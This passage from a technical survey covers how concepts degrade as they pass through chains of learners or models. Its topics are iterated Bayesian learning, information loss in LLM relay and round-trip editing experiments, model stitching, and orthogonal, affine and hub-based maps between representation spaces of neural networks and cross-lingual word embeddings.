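A theory from research on the evolution of language offers one explanation of where attractors come from. In *iterated learning*, each learner infers a rule from examples that the previous learner produced, then produces examples for the next. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analysed learners who start with a *prior*, a probability for each possible rule *h* before they see any examples. When the examples *d* arrive, a learner updates these to the *posterior*:

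$$p(h\mid d)=\frac{p(d\mid h)\,p(h)}{\sum_{h'}p(d\mid h')\,p(h')}$$

Suppose each learner picks a rule at random with these posterior probabilities, and all learners share the same prior. In the long run, the probability that a learner holds a given rule equals that rule's prior probability, whatever the first message was.

If one learner's rule follows the prior, the rule and the examples it produces have the joint probability $p(d\mid h)\,p(h)$. The next learner draws a rule from the posterior for those examples, which gives the same joint probability, so its rule also follows the prior. A chain that starts from any other distribution approaches the prior, provided it can eventually get from any rule to any other and does not simply cycle among them.

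For example, suppose a broad concept of flattery includes sincere but excessive praise and a narrow one doesn't. The chain starts with someone who holds the broad concept, but every later learner has a prior of 20% for the broad concept and 80% for the narrow one. Each passes on one label for a piece of sincere but excessive praise, and the label matches the learner's own concept 90% of the time.

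If a learner sees the label "flattery", the posterior probability of the broad concept is

$$\frac{0.9\times0.2}{0.9\times0.2+0.1\times0.8}\approx0.69$$

If the label is "not flattery", it is about 0.03. Someone with the broad concept sends the first label 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time, so the next learner also adopts the broad concept with a probability of 0.63 and switches to the narrow one with a probability of 0.37. The same calculation for someone with the narrow concept gives a 0.09 probability of switching to broad. In the long run, the share of learners with the broad concept depends only on the two switching rates:

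$$\frac{0.094}{0.094+0.374}=0.20$$

This is the prior. The difference between a chain that starts with the broad concept and one that starts with the narrow concept shrinks at each link to 1 − 0.094 − 0.374 = 0.53 of its previous size. This ratio acts as the growth factor L.

| Links after the start | Random choice, one label | Random choice, three labels | Most probable concept, one label |
|---|---|---|---|
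| 1 | 63% | 89% | 90% |
| 2 | 43% | 80% | 82% |
| 5 | 23% | 59% | 66% |
| 10 | 20% | 39% | 55% |
| Long run | 20% | 20% | 50% |

The table shows the probability that a learner still holds the broad concept. More labels per link slow the loss but don't change the final probability, which is 20% with either one label or three. Labels from the original source at every link would change that final probability, because learners would no longer depend only on their predecessors.

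The last column applies to learners who always adopt the most probable concept. With a single label, they adopt whichever concept it favors, because the probability of the broad concept is then either 0.69 or 0.03. Errors are equally common in both directions, and the chain ends at 50%. But if the prior for the broad concept is 5% instead of 20%, even the label "flattery" leaves the narrow concept more probable, and the broad one disappears at the first link. With the same 5% prior and three labels per link, the broad concept survives in the long run in only 0.4% of cases. These learners' prior can therefore have no effect on the long-run result or an exaggerated one, depending on how strong the prior is and how much evidence each link passes on.

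*Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) applied the method to GPT-4. In each round, the model estimated a coin's chance of heads from the results of ten flips, and a program used that estimate to simulate the next ten. The chains started with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads, but after 12 rounds most were close to 0% or 100%, as in similar experiments with people.

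It is less certain that such endpoints are priors in the full sense. In a task about causes, Zhu and Griffiths used the endpoints of the chains to predict answers that GPT-4 gave separately. When a cause made an effect more likely, the predictions correlated at 0.86 with the answers, hardly better than the 0.85 from a prior that treats all possibilities alike. When a cause prevented an effect, the difference was larger, with 0.79 for the endpoints and 0.72 for the other prior. Treating endpoints as priors also assumes that the model draws its answers at random from a posterior. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) returns to the task of estimating proportions and proposes a way to tell whether a model samples its answers like this or chooses them deterministically. Perez and colleagues avoid the question by defining attractors from the texts alone.

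### Results with stronger models

Mohamed and colleagues tested only models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from 2023 and 2024. Their ranking of bridge languages, their results for mixed chains and their tests of temperature and prompts all come from these models. The attractor experiments used models from the same period. Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o-mini had weaker attractors than GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B and Mixtral 8x7B, which suggests that better models preserve more of a text. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) also finds that how well each model copies a message matters more in a relay than how well it writes.

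Experiments with newer models use different tasks but still find large losses. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran chains of 100 links with Gemini 3.0 Flash, asking it each time to share the important parts of a message with the next AI agent. They began with a 195-word news article and tracked 26 of its details. On average, 8.8 survived, and most of the loss occurred in the first 20 links. The name of the city survived in every chain, but half of the cautious phrases, such as "likely to increase", were gone after one link. The article shrank to about 50 words, so some of this loss occurred because the instruction invites summarising.

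A second test is harder to explain in this way. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain, which scored between 2.4 and 7.2 on a ten-point certainty scale. After 100 links, the average scores of all ten lay within 0.6 points of each other, at around 4.4. The chain had moved tentative and confident versions toward the same moderate level, almost erasing the distinction between a guess and an established fact. A test of only moderately confident texts would have shown hardly any drift. Human readers rated text from the end of such chains as more credible and polished than the originals, although they remembered fewer facts from it.

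Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested 19 models on documents from 52 professional fields. In each round trip, a model made an edit and then reversed it. For example, it split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense and then merged them back in date order. A perfect model would return the original. After ten round trips, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 81% for similarity to the original, Claude 4.6 Opus 73% and GPT 5.4 72%. GPT-4o, which is 16 months older than GPT 5.4, scored 15%. After 50 round trips, GPT 5.4 was below 60% and still declining, though more slowly. Python programming was the only field in which most models preserved the documents almost perfectly.

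About 80% of this damage came from occasional large failures, in which a document lost at least 10 points in one round trip, rather than from small errors. Many other round trips were nearly perfect. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a large failure on the first round trip in 6.5% of chains. If these failures were independent and equally likely on every round trip, 49% of chains would have had at least one by the tenth, but only 38% did. The lower figure is what one would expect if some documents are much harder than others.

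Rare failures also make short tests unreliable. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after one round trip, at 91.5% and 91.1%, but after ten they had fallen to 48% and 64%.

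## Mapping one model's representations onto another's

A concept can also pass from one model to another without words, through a map between their representation spaces. Such a map is a single link in the chain, and its error consists of the mismatch the map leaves and any change the second model's layers then make to that mismatch.

### Model stitching

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the standard test for such maps, *model stitching*, in 2015. A researcher takes the early layers of model A, adds a small map, and continues with the later layers of model B. If $f_A$ stands for A's early layers, S for the map and $g_B$ for B's later layers, the hybrid computes

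$$h(x)=g_B\big(S(f_A(x))\big)$$

Training changes only the map. If the hybrid is about as accurate as model B, the two models count as stitchable at that layer. Researchers usually restrict the map to a matrix and a constant, so that it cannot learn the task by itself.

In 2021, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak stitched together networks that had the same architecture but had been trained from different random starting points or with different objectives. Stitching caused little loss of accuracy, which the researchers took as evidence that successful networks learn roughly the same internal representations.

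*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) distinguishes two ways to train the map. *Direct matching* makes the converted vector as similar as possible to the one that model B computes for the same input. *Task loss matching* trains the map so that the hybrid gives the right answers, without comparing the converted vector to B's own. A map trained this second way can succeed by passing B's later layers vectors that B would never produce.

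### Three ways to connect two spaces

Direct matching needs inputs that both models have processed, called *anchors*. Put model A's vectors for the anchors in the rows of a matrix X and model B's in the rows of Y, and subtract the average from each. The best affine map, meaning a matrix plus a constant, then uses the least-squares matrix

$$W=(X^{\top}X)^{-1}X^{\top}Y$$

This formula requires enough varied anchors for the inverse to exist. An affine map can rotate, stretch and skew the space.

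An orthogonal map can only rotate or reflect it. Finding the best one is the *orthogonal Procrustes problem*:

$$\min_Q \|XQ-Y\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad Q^{\top}Q=I$$

The solution comes from a singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a rotation or reflection, a stretch along the axes, and another rotation or reflection. If $X^{\top}Y=U\Sigma V^{\top}$, the best map is $Q=UV^{\top}$, which leaves out the stretch Σ. Balogh and Jelasity (2024) note in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* that the remaining error can be calculated without finding Q. It equals $\|X\|^2+\|Y\|^2$ minus twice the sum of the diagonal entries of Σ.

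Suppose two models represent four words as follows.

| Word | Model A | Model B | A after orthogonal map | A after affine map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| praise | (2, 0) | (0.2, 2) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| honest | (0, 1) | (−2.2, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−2, 0) |
| criticism | (−2, 0) | (0.2, −2) | (0, −2) | (0, −2) |
| dishonest | (0, −1) | (1.8, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |

Here

$$X^{\top}Y=\begin{pmatrix}0&8\\-4&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad Q=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

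so the best orthogonal map is a quarter turn. Its squared errors add up to 2.16, and nearly all of this comes from "honest" and "dishonest", which model B places twice as far apart as model A does. The affine map can stretch that direction, which reduces the total to 0.16. It still misses every word by 0.2, because the remaining difference isn't a rotation, stretch or shift.

The effect on the concept depends on where model B's boundary lies. If B classifies a word as honest when the first number is below −1.5, the affine map preserves the classification of all four words, while the orthogonal map moves "honest" to the wrong side. The affine map fits more closely, but its error growth factor is 2, so it doubles any error already in A's vector along the honesty direction, whereas the orthogonal map leaves the size of such an error unchanged.

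*Relative representations*, which Moschella and colleagues introduced in 2023, need no fitted map. They describe an item by its similarity to each of *k* anchors:

$$r(x)=\big(\cos(x,a_1),\dots,\cos(x,a_k)\big)$$

The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. An item's description is the list of its cosines with the anchors. If two models' spaces differ only by a rotation, a reflection and an overall change of scale, every item has the same description in both. Suppose "flattery" is at (2, −1) in model A and (2, 2) in model B. With "praise" and "honest" as anchors, its description is (0.89, −0.45) in model A and (0.77, −0.71) in model B. The descriptions differ mainly because model B stretches the honesty direction, which changes the angles. A practical drawback is that the later layers have to be trained on such descriptions.

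In *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment*, Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2023) compared these methods by connecting classifiers to networks they had not been trained with. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the classifiers averaged 76% accuracy with their own networks and 7% with raw vectors from a different one. Relative representations raised accuracy with a different network to 30%, a least-squares linear map to 62%, an affine map fitted step by step to 68%, and an orthogonal map to 71%.

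The orthogonal map beat the least-squares linear map in all nine tests of this kind, five with images and four with text. Every orthogonal map is also linear, so the least-squares map must fit the anchors at least as well, and its disadvantage can appear only on new items. The team used about as many anchors as the vectors had dimensions, which gives an unrestricted matrix enough freedom to fit the anchors' quirks. A small residual on the anchors is therefore a poor estimate of link error, which has to be measured on other items.

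### From the stitch to the output

The later layers of model B can enlarge a mismatch or shrink it. Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, derive a limit on the result. They start from *kernel alignment*, which compares two models without any map. For each model, list the similarity of every pair of inputs in a table K, using the products of their vectors. The alignment of the two tables is

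$$A(K_1,K_2)=\frac{\langle K_1,K_2\rangle}{\sqrt{\langle K_1,K_1\rangle\,\langle K_2,K_2\rangle}}$$

where the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. The score is 1 if the tables are the same apart from scale. For the four words above it is 0.85.

The bound itself uses a variant of this measure. Let Ã be the average squared error that remains after the best linear map from A's vectors to B's, $R_B$ the average squared error of model B's answers, and L the growth factor of B's later layers. The hybrid's error then satisfies

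$$R_{\text{hybrid}}\le R_B+L^2\tilde A+2L\sqrt{\tilde A\,R_B}$$

Taking square roots makes this easier to read:

$$\sqrt{R_{\text{hybrid}}}\le\sqrt{R_B}+L\sqrt{\tilde A}$$

This is the basic bound for a chain again. The later layers multiply the mismatch at the stitch by at most L, and model B adds its own error. For the four words, Ã is 0.04, and its square root is 0.2. If B's typical error is 0.1 and L is 2, the hybrid's typical error is at most 2 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5.

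The proof requires a linear map, a finite L and a squared-error loss. It extends to other kinds of map if Ã is redefined as the error of the best map of that kind. A finite L again excludes a hard yes-or-no decision but allows the score behind it. Insulla and colleagues also point out that well-aligned representations can be stitched, but stitchable ones need not be well aligned. In the four-word example, if the stretch were the only difference between the two models, a linear map would be exact, but their kernel alignment would still be just 0.86.

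Small errors at a stitch can grow in the later layers of large image models. In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stitched DINOv2, which learned from images alone, to SigLIP2, which learned from images with text. Both models have 24 layers. Direct matching brought the vectors at the stitch to within about a thousandth of their targets, but the vectors at the final layer differed far more, especially when many layers followed the stitch.

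The team then trained the map to match model B's final vectors instead. The mismatch at the stitch stayed about as small, but the mismatch at the end shrank considerably. Two maps with equally small errors at the stitch can therefore have very different effects, depending on how sensitive the later layers are to the directions of those errors. A developer who measures the mismatch only at the stitch will miss this difference.

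Task loss matching did worst at early layers. With the stitch at layer 2 and DINOv2 as the first model, the hybrid classified 25% of the test images correctly, compared with 49% after direct matching and 51% after matching the final vectors. Mai and colleagues suggest that the training signal has to pass back through too many fixed layers to guide the map well. Training on the task from a map that already matched the final vectors raised accuracy to 52% at layer 2 and 72% at layer 22.

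### Moving features between language models

Researchers have used maps to transfer individual concepts between language models. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted affine maps between a smaller and a larger model in each of three families: Pythia (70 and 160 million parameters), GPT-2 (small and medium) and Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion). They used direct matching and added a penalty that pushed each map to undo the one in the other direction.

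They first measured how well each hybrid predicted the next token, using cross-entropy, where lower is better.

| Family | Small model | Large model | Small into large | Large into small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Every hybrid predicted worse than either of the two models it combined, though the hybrid that fed GPT-2 small into GPT-2 medium was only 0.01 worse than GPT-2 small. The later layers of a large model cannot recover distinctions that the small model's early layers did not encode.

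Chen and colleagues then used the maps to transfer three kinds of tool between models. One was the *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks a model's vector down into a few active features from a large learned list, many of which people can interpret. Without further training, transferred autoencoders performed clearly worse than ones trained on the larger model. This is partly because a linear map from a space with fewer dimensions can reach only part of the larger space, and features outside that part are lost.

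The transferred autoencoders were still a good starting point for training. In the Pythia pair, an autoencoder that started from the transferred version needed 30% to 50% less computation than one trained from scratch to explain about 90% of the variation in the larger model's vectors, even counting the computation used to fit the map. For small autoencoders, fitting the map took more computation than it saved.

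A *probe* is a simple classifier that detects a concept in a model's vectors. Averaged over eight yes-or-no tasks, probes trained on the smaller Pythia model worked about as well on the larger model's converted vectors as probes trained directly on the larger model. A probe seems to need little more than a concept's rough direction to detect it.

Transferring steering vectors gave mixed results. The team transferred vectors that make Gemma 2 reply in a given language without being asked to in the prompt. Some worked nearly as well as vectors computed in the receiving model, while others had almost no effect. An average over all languages would hide this difference. Results were better for more common languages. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well.

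A similar split appeared among the autoencoder features in GPT-2. Features for sentence structure, such as one that responds to the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently. Features for meaning tended to transfer either very well or badly. One structural feature largely deactivates a particular attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. It did the same in the larger model but also activated a head there, an effect the researchers could not explain. A probe would have missed this side effect because it tests only whether a feature is present, not what the model does with it.

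These results come from pairs of models within one family. The models share a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and were trained on the same data. Chen and colleagues fitted the maps on general internet text and leave open how well the maps would work between families or on chat conversations.

### Alignment without matched examples

All the maps so far depend on anchors, but in some cases the shape of the two sets of vectors is enough. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu (2026), in *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching*, scale all vectors to length 1, so that they lie on a sphere, and rotate one set until it fits the other. For a rotation R, the quality of the fit is

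$$J(R)=\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i,j}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\theta_{ij}^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the rotated point *i* of the first set and point *j* of the second, *m* and *n* are the sizes of the sets, and σ determines how close two points must be to count. The score is high when crowded regions of one set lie over crowded regions of the other. Because the search can get stuck in a poor position, the program starts from 50 random rotations and keeps the result with the highest score.

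The tests used pairs of image classifiers with identical architectures and 1,024 images for the alignment. With matched images, an orthogonal map gave hybrids 96.8% accuracy on handwritten digits (MNIST), 73.5% on CIFAR-10 and 34.5% on CIFAR-100. Without matched images, the new method reached 96.6%, 72.8% and 31.2%, while an earlier unsupervised method reached 27.7%, 19.6% and 1.4%. For more complex spaces, such as word vectors in different languages, the new method often needs some anchors. In one test with English and French, it found far more correct translations than other methods when anchors were very scarce.

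Symmetry limits any such method. In the four-word example, model B's points form the same pattern when turned upside down. Without labels, a map that swaps "praise" and "criticism" therefore fits exactly as well as the correct one, so the concept could be reversed even when the fit is perfect. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026), a doctoral thesis that covers fourteen alignment methods, uses known correspondences to break such symmetries. Real spaces are less regular than this example, but a few labelled pairs are an easy way to check for a reversed concept.

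### Whether a working hybrid shows a shared concept

In 2022, *Model Stitching* reported that hybrid networks could be accurate even when they fed the output of a late layer of one network into a much earlier layer of another. This is hard to reconcile with Bansal and colleagues' earlier argument that networks with very different internal representations would fail to stitch.

*Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) later tested this directly. The researchers trained one model to recognise grey handwritten digits and another to recognise plain coloured squares. They connected the colour model to the later layers of the digit model through a map, which they trained to assign each colour to a digit class. The hybrid classified the squares with 100% accuracy, higher than the digit model's 99% on digits. The two models were therefore compatible by the usual criterion,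 even though the squares contained no digits.

Smith and colleagues also replaced the first model with noise. They generated random vectors in clusters, one per class, and fed them through a map into a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. When the vectors entered at the third block of layers or later, the network assigned more than 96% of them to the intended class, compared with less than 5% when they entered at either of the first two blocks. The same network classified 76% of real photographs correctly. In another test, all but the last layer of an ImageNet model was joined to the last layer of a birdsong classifier, and the combined model sorted photographs of ten kinds of object with 88% accuracy. Accuracy stayed below 20% when the models were joined at either of the first two blocks.

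Smith and colleagues attribute these results to clustering. A classifier's later layers only need each class to arrive in a separate region, and in a space with hundreds of dimensions an affine map can usually send ten cluster centres to any ten points. When the researchers made the noise clusters overlap more, accuracy fell. The map can also rename the classes. They stitched a digit model to itself and trained the map on shifted labels, which produced hybrids that classified a 7 as an 8. These hybrids scored as accurate only because the test used the same wrong labels.

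The theory of Insulla and colleagues includes a related case, in which everything after the stitch is a single linear layer. A linear map followed by that layer is equivalent to one new linear layer, so training the map on the task amounts to training a new output layer for model A. The hybrid's lowest possible error then equals model A's and gives no information about how model B represents anything.

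Mai and colleagues faced a milder form of the problem, because their hybrids often outperformed both original models and some of that gain could have come from the map. As a control, they inserted the same kind of map into each model on its own and trained it in the same way. The hybrids still did better, so the second model contributed something the map alone could not. This is good evidence that the two models have complementary abilities, but it doesn't identify any concept they share.

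One response to such results is to blame the training method. Balogh and Jelasity stitched layers within a single network and tested which layer was most similar to a given one, which should always be the layer itself. Direct matching got this right every time. Task loss matching got it right in 64% of cases for one type of image network and 24% for another. They argue that task loss matching creates unnatural vectors that happen to produce the right answers, and they recommend direct matching for measuring similarity.

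That helps, but it isn't sufficient. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, trained a model on images in which the colour of an added pixel revealed the class. On ordinary images, it did barely better than chance. But when they stitched its deeper layers to a normal classifier, using images with both the pixel and the normal content, the two scored as highly similar under every training method, including direct matching. Both cues indicated the same class on those images, so a map could translate one into the other.

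To address this, they make a new image for each training image by adjusting random noise until the first model represents the two almost identically. If the first model uses only the pixel, the new image may have the right pixel and be meaningless otherwise. They then train the map to predict the second model's own responses to these new images, and test it on normal ones. A second model that relies on the same information as the first responds to the new images much as it does to the originals, but if it relies on the content of the picture, its responses differ and the map learns the wrong correspondence. In this test, the similarity between the pixel model and the normal classifier fell to chance, while networks that differed only in their random starting point remained much more similar.

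Athanasiadis and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and they acknowledge that there is no independent measure of how similar two models are. The underlying problem also applies to language models. Suppose model A recognises flattery by its exclamation marks and model B by its insincerity. If every test reply has both features or neither, a map between the models will look almost perfect. Testing it on flattery without exclamation marks, and on sincere praise full of them, would reveal the difference. The probes and steering vectors of Chen and colleagues provide better evidence than a hybrid's overall accuracy because they test particular concepts, and steering also tests how the receiving model uses them. But these methods too can only distinguish two concepts if the test includes cases where one applies and the other doesn't.

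## Chaining maps between languages and between models

When one map follows another, the second is applied to vectors that the first has already slightly misplaced. Word vectors are a clear example. A program computes a word's vector from the contexts where the word appears. Programs trained separately on Italian and Portuguese give words with the same meaning quite different vectors, but the words form similar patterns in the two spaces. A rotation can therefore be used to translate an Italian word by moving its vector into the Portuguese space, where the nearest Portuguese word is the translation.

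### From Italian to Portuguese through English

*Unsupervised Hyperalignment for Multilingual Word Embeddings* (Alaux, Grave and colleagues, 2018) compares two ways to translate words from Italian to Portuguese. A direct map translated 78.1% of the test words correctly, while a map into English followed by a map from English into Portuguese translated 70.7% correctly. English is the *hub* here, the shared language or space through which translations pass.

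Write $Q_{AB}$ for the map from A to B. A vector *x* that travels from A to C through B ends at $x\,Q_{AB}Q_{BC}$. If the three spaces were exact rotations of one another and every fit were perfect, this would be the same as $x\,Q_{AC}$. With real data, in general,

$$Q_{AB}\,Q_{BC}\neq Q_{AC}$$

Each fit minimises the mismatch for its own pair of languages, so the Italian–English and English–Portuguese fits involve different compromises. Only the direct Italian–Portuguese fit compares Italian vectors with Portuguese ones.

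A chain of maps can be less accurate even when its individual maps are more accurate. Alaux and colleagues tested two ways of initializing the fit on six languages, with separate maps to and from English. The first gave 78.6% accuracy for translations to and from English and 69.8% for translations between the other languages, which combine two maps through English. The second gave 77.8% and 71.5%. The team suspects the difference comes from whether the method first subtracts the average vector.

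Some of the loss also arises at the end, when the program looks up the nearest word. Some words lie close to many others, so the program picks them too often. A rule called CSLS corrects for this by lowering the scores of pairs in crowded regions. In tests with three languages, composing separately fitted maps led to a loss of 6 to 8 points with the plain rule and only about 2 with CSLS. The composed vector is equally far from its target under both rules, but CSLS turns fewer of these errors into wrong words.

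### What the second map does to the first map's error

Suppose the first map misses B's own vector *y* by $e_1$, and the second map, given *y*, would miss C's vector *z* by $e_2$. Then

$$x\,Q_{AB}Q_{BC}=(y+e_1)\,Q_{BC}=z+e_2+e_1Q_{BC}$$

If $Q_{BC}$ is orthogonal, $e_1Q_{BC}$ has the same length as $e_1$ but points in a new direction. The total error is therefore at most the sum of the two errors' lengths, which is the general bound with a growth factor of 1. It is often less, because two unrelated errors in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly at right angles. For example, two errors of length 0.2 usually combine to about 0.28.

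A general linear map can stretch some directions and shrink others. If it scales one direction by 1.5 and another by 0.6, an error of 0.2 becomes 0.30 in the first direction and 0.12 in the second. After five such maps with the same directions, the error is 1.5 in the first and 0.016 in the second. But real distinctions shrink along with the error. Two words that were 1 apart in the shrinking direction end up 0.08 apart, so an error of 0.2 introduced by the last map is enough to confuse them.

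Least-squares maps tend to shrink properties that are only weakly correlated between two models, because predicting values near the average keeps the squared error low. If a property is measured on the same scale in every model and has a correlation of 0.9 between each model and the next, the best-fitting slope at each link is 0.9. After ten links, a difference of 1 in the first model produces a difference of only 0.35 in the last. A developer who used the same cut-off for the concept in every model would find fewer clear cases of it at each link.

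A stretch can also be correct, as in the four-word example, and a chain of rotations leaves such differences uncorrected.

### Fitting the maps together and choosing the hub

The remedy of Alaux and colleagues is to fit all the maps at once and to include the pairs that matter later. If $X_i$ holds the word vectors of language *i* and $Q_i$ is its map into the common space, they minimise

$$\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}\,\ell\big(X_iQ_i,\;P_{ij}X_jQ_j\big)$$

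Here ℓ measures mismatch, $P_{ij}$ records which word in one language matches which in the other, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight of that pair of languages. The program finds the matches without a dictionary. If the sum contains only pairs with English, this is the old method. Adding the Italian–Portuguese pair shifts both languages' maps a little, so that they align with each other as well as with English.

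Joint fitting raised accuracy from 61.7% to 68.3% for German to French through English. For Finnish and Hungarian, it raised accuracy from 31.9% to 42.4%, close to the 45.6% of a direct map. Across eleven languages, average accuracy for indirect translation rose from 51.7% to 55.3%, while accuracy to and from English hardly changed because pairs with English were given extra weight. With equal weights, indirect translation improved further, to 56.9%, but accuracy to and from English fell from 69.4% to 65.5%, since one rotation per language cannot suit every partner equally well.

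The eleven-language averages need some caution. Many of these pairs had no test dictionary, so the team built dictionaries for them by linking two English ones, which favors translations reached through English. The Italian-Portuguese comparison doesn't have this problem, because the standard collection has a separate dictionary for that pair.

Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2019), in *Should All Cross-Lingual Embeddings Speak English?*, show how many errors linking dictionaries through English can introduce. Greek has different forms of "peaceful" for different genders and numbers, and a Greek–English dictionary translates four of them as the same English word. An English–Italian dictionary translates that word as *pacifico*, *pacifici* and *pacifica*, so each of the four Greek forms is paired with all three Italian ones, although at least the number should match. When Anastasopoulos and Neubig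 removed such mismatches, they deleted about 60% of the entries in the 2,964 affected dictionaries.

A composed rotation avoids this loss because it never converts the vector to an English word. It is reversible, so whatever the Greek vector encodes about gender is still there in the English space. But if the fit matches all four Greek forms to one English vector, it doesn't determine which direction in the English space should represent gender, and the next map may send gender in the wrong direction.

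Anastasopoulos and Neubig also varied the hub. English was the best hub for only 17 of 90 language pairs in a group of ten languages, and for 7 of 42 in a group of seven more distant languages. Using English throughout scored an average of 1.3 and 1.0 points lower, respectively, than using the best hub for each pair. A developer could not expect to gain that much, because the best hubs were chosen using the test results and some will have won by luck. English still did better than a hub chosen at random, but the advantage over a random hub was about twice as large for Spanish and Galician in the first group, and about four times as large for Russian in the second.

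The best hub for a pair of languages was almost always a third language, and accuracy tended to be higher when the hub was less closely related to the pair. The best hub also depends on the task. A program trained to label parts of speech in Portuguese labelled 36.5% of Galician words correctly with Portuguese as the hub and 23.8% with Galician as the hub. Across the pairs tested, hubs that were good for translating words were no better than others for labelling parts of speech.

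### One map per model

The same problem arises when many neural networks have to exchange vectors. Achara, Gaintseva and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-way Representation Alignment*, replace the maps between pairs with a hub that belongs to no single model. Each model *m* gets one orthogonal map $Q_m$ into a common space U. The method is called generalised Procrustes analysis, and it minimises

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M}\|X_mQ_m-U\|^2$$

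The algorithm sets U to the average of all the rotated sets of vectors, rotates each model's vectors again to fit this average, and repeats both steps. Each rotation is an ordinary Procrustes fit.

To translate from model *n* to model *m*, a vector goes into the common space and out again, so the map is $Q_nQ_m^{\top}$. A detour through a third model *k* makes no difference, because the middle terms cancel:

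$$Q_nQ_k^{\top}\,Q_kQ_m^{\top}=Q_nQ_m^{\top}$$

Linking 20 models directly would take 380 maps, one for each ordered pair, while the hub needs 20. Every translation also takes two steps however many models there are, so errors can't build up over a long chain. When Achara and colleagues added ten image models one at a time to a hub of ten, keeping the old maps fixed, accuracy averaged only 0.2 points lower than with a complete refit.

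A jointly fitted hub can also repair a weak connection between two models. The team took two image models and replaced 85% of their training images with black-and-white outlines. A direct rotation between the two then worked poorly. Next, the team placed the pair in a hub with models trained on normal photographs. Each time they added more of these models, accuracy between the two weak models on normal images rose. The weak models have little in common, but the other models give both a steadier target.

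For word vectors too, adding languages to a hub seems to help mainly when the direct link is weak. For Azerbaijani and Czech, Anastasopoulos and Neubig obtained an average accuracy of 25.8% with two languages and 33.9% with ten. For Russian and Ukrainian, which are easy to align directly, adding five other languages, most of them distant, lowered the average from 57.5% to 55.6%.

Strict rotation reduces accuracy when the task is to find matching items. Achara and colleagues used separate language models for up to ten languages and tested how often a sentence from a TED talk retrieved its translation.

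| Method | 3 languages | 5 languages | 10 languages | Worst pair of the 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rotation for each pair | 57.1% | 47.1% | 43.0% | 23.0% |
| Hub with rotations | 57.2% | 47.4% | 43.3% | 23.6% |
| Hub with general linear maps | 62.8% | 53.1% | 48.7% | 28.8% |
| Hub with rotations and a correction | 63.7% | 55.3% | 50.3% | 31.4% |

The first two rows are almost identical, so going through the hub worked about as well as direct rotations. Taking two steps therefore does not inevitably cause a loss like the 7.4 points that Italian and Portuguese lost through English. The gap between the second row and the last two comes from using rotations, which cannot give less weight to features specific to one language.

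The correction in the last row is a small network, shared by all models, that moves each vector towards the average direction of the models' vectors for the same item. It depends on that average being right. In a hub of only two models, with outlines in place of half the images, accuracy fell from 71.9% with rotations alone to 64.3% with the correction. Moving vectors towards the average could also weaken an unusual concept that only one model represents correctly.

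### A hub learned without matched examples

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces *vec2vec*, a method that learns a hub for models that turn whole texts into vectors. The training data never includes vectors for the same text from two models. Small networks carry each model's vectors into the hub, which is a shared space, and out again. A second set of networks is trained to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, while the translator is trained to make them indistinguishable. Training also requires that a vector return unchanged after going into the hub and back to its own model, or to the other model and back, and that two texts be as similar after translation as before.

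Jha and colleagues trained a translator, *vec2vec*, for each pair of five text models, with a million texts per model. They then checked whether each translated vector was closest to the vector of the same text among 8,192 candidates. The test is not very informative for six of the twenty directions, because the untranslated vectors were already closest to the right match at least 99% of the time. In the other fourteen, untranslated vectors did no better than chance, while *vec2vec* matched 82% to 100% of texts correctly. The correct vector ranked between 1.0 and 2.9 on average, compared with about 4,096 for random guessing.

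A translated vector can match the right text and still be far from the correct vector. One translator found the right text 99% of the time, though the average cosine between its output and the correct vector was 0.80, an angle of about 37 degrees. It still found the right text because the vectors of unrelated texts were even further away. If an orthogonal map with an independent error of the same size came next, the cosine would fall to about 0.64, and after five such links in total it would be 0.33.

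The translators also did worse on unfamiliar material. They were trained on Wikipedia texts, and on medical records the same fourteen matched between 1% and 60% of texts. Translators between the text models and CLIP, which also learned from images, matched between 0% and 72%. Training is also unstable, so the team runs it from several starting points and keeps the best result.

### When composed maps work almost as well as direct ones

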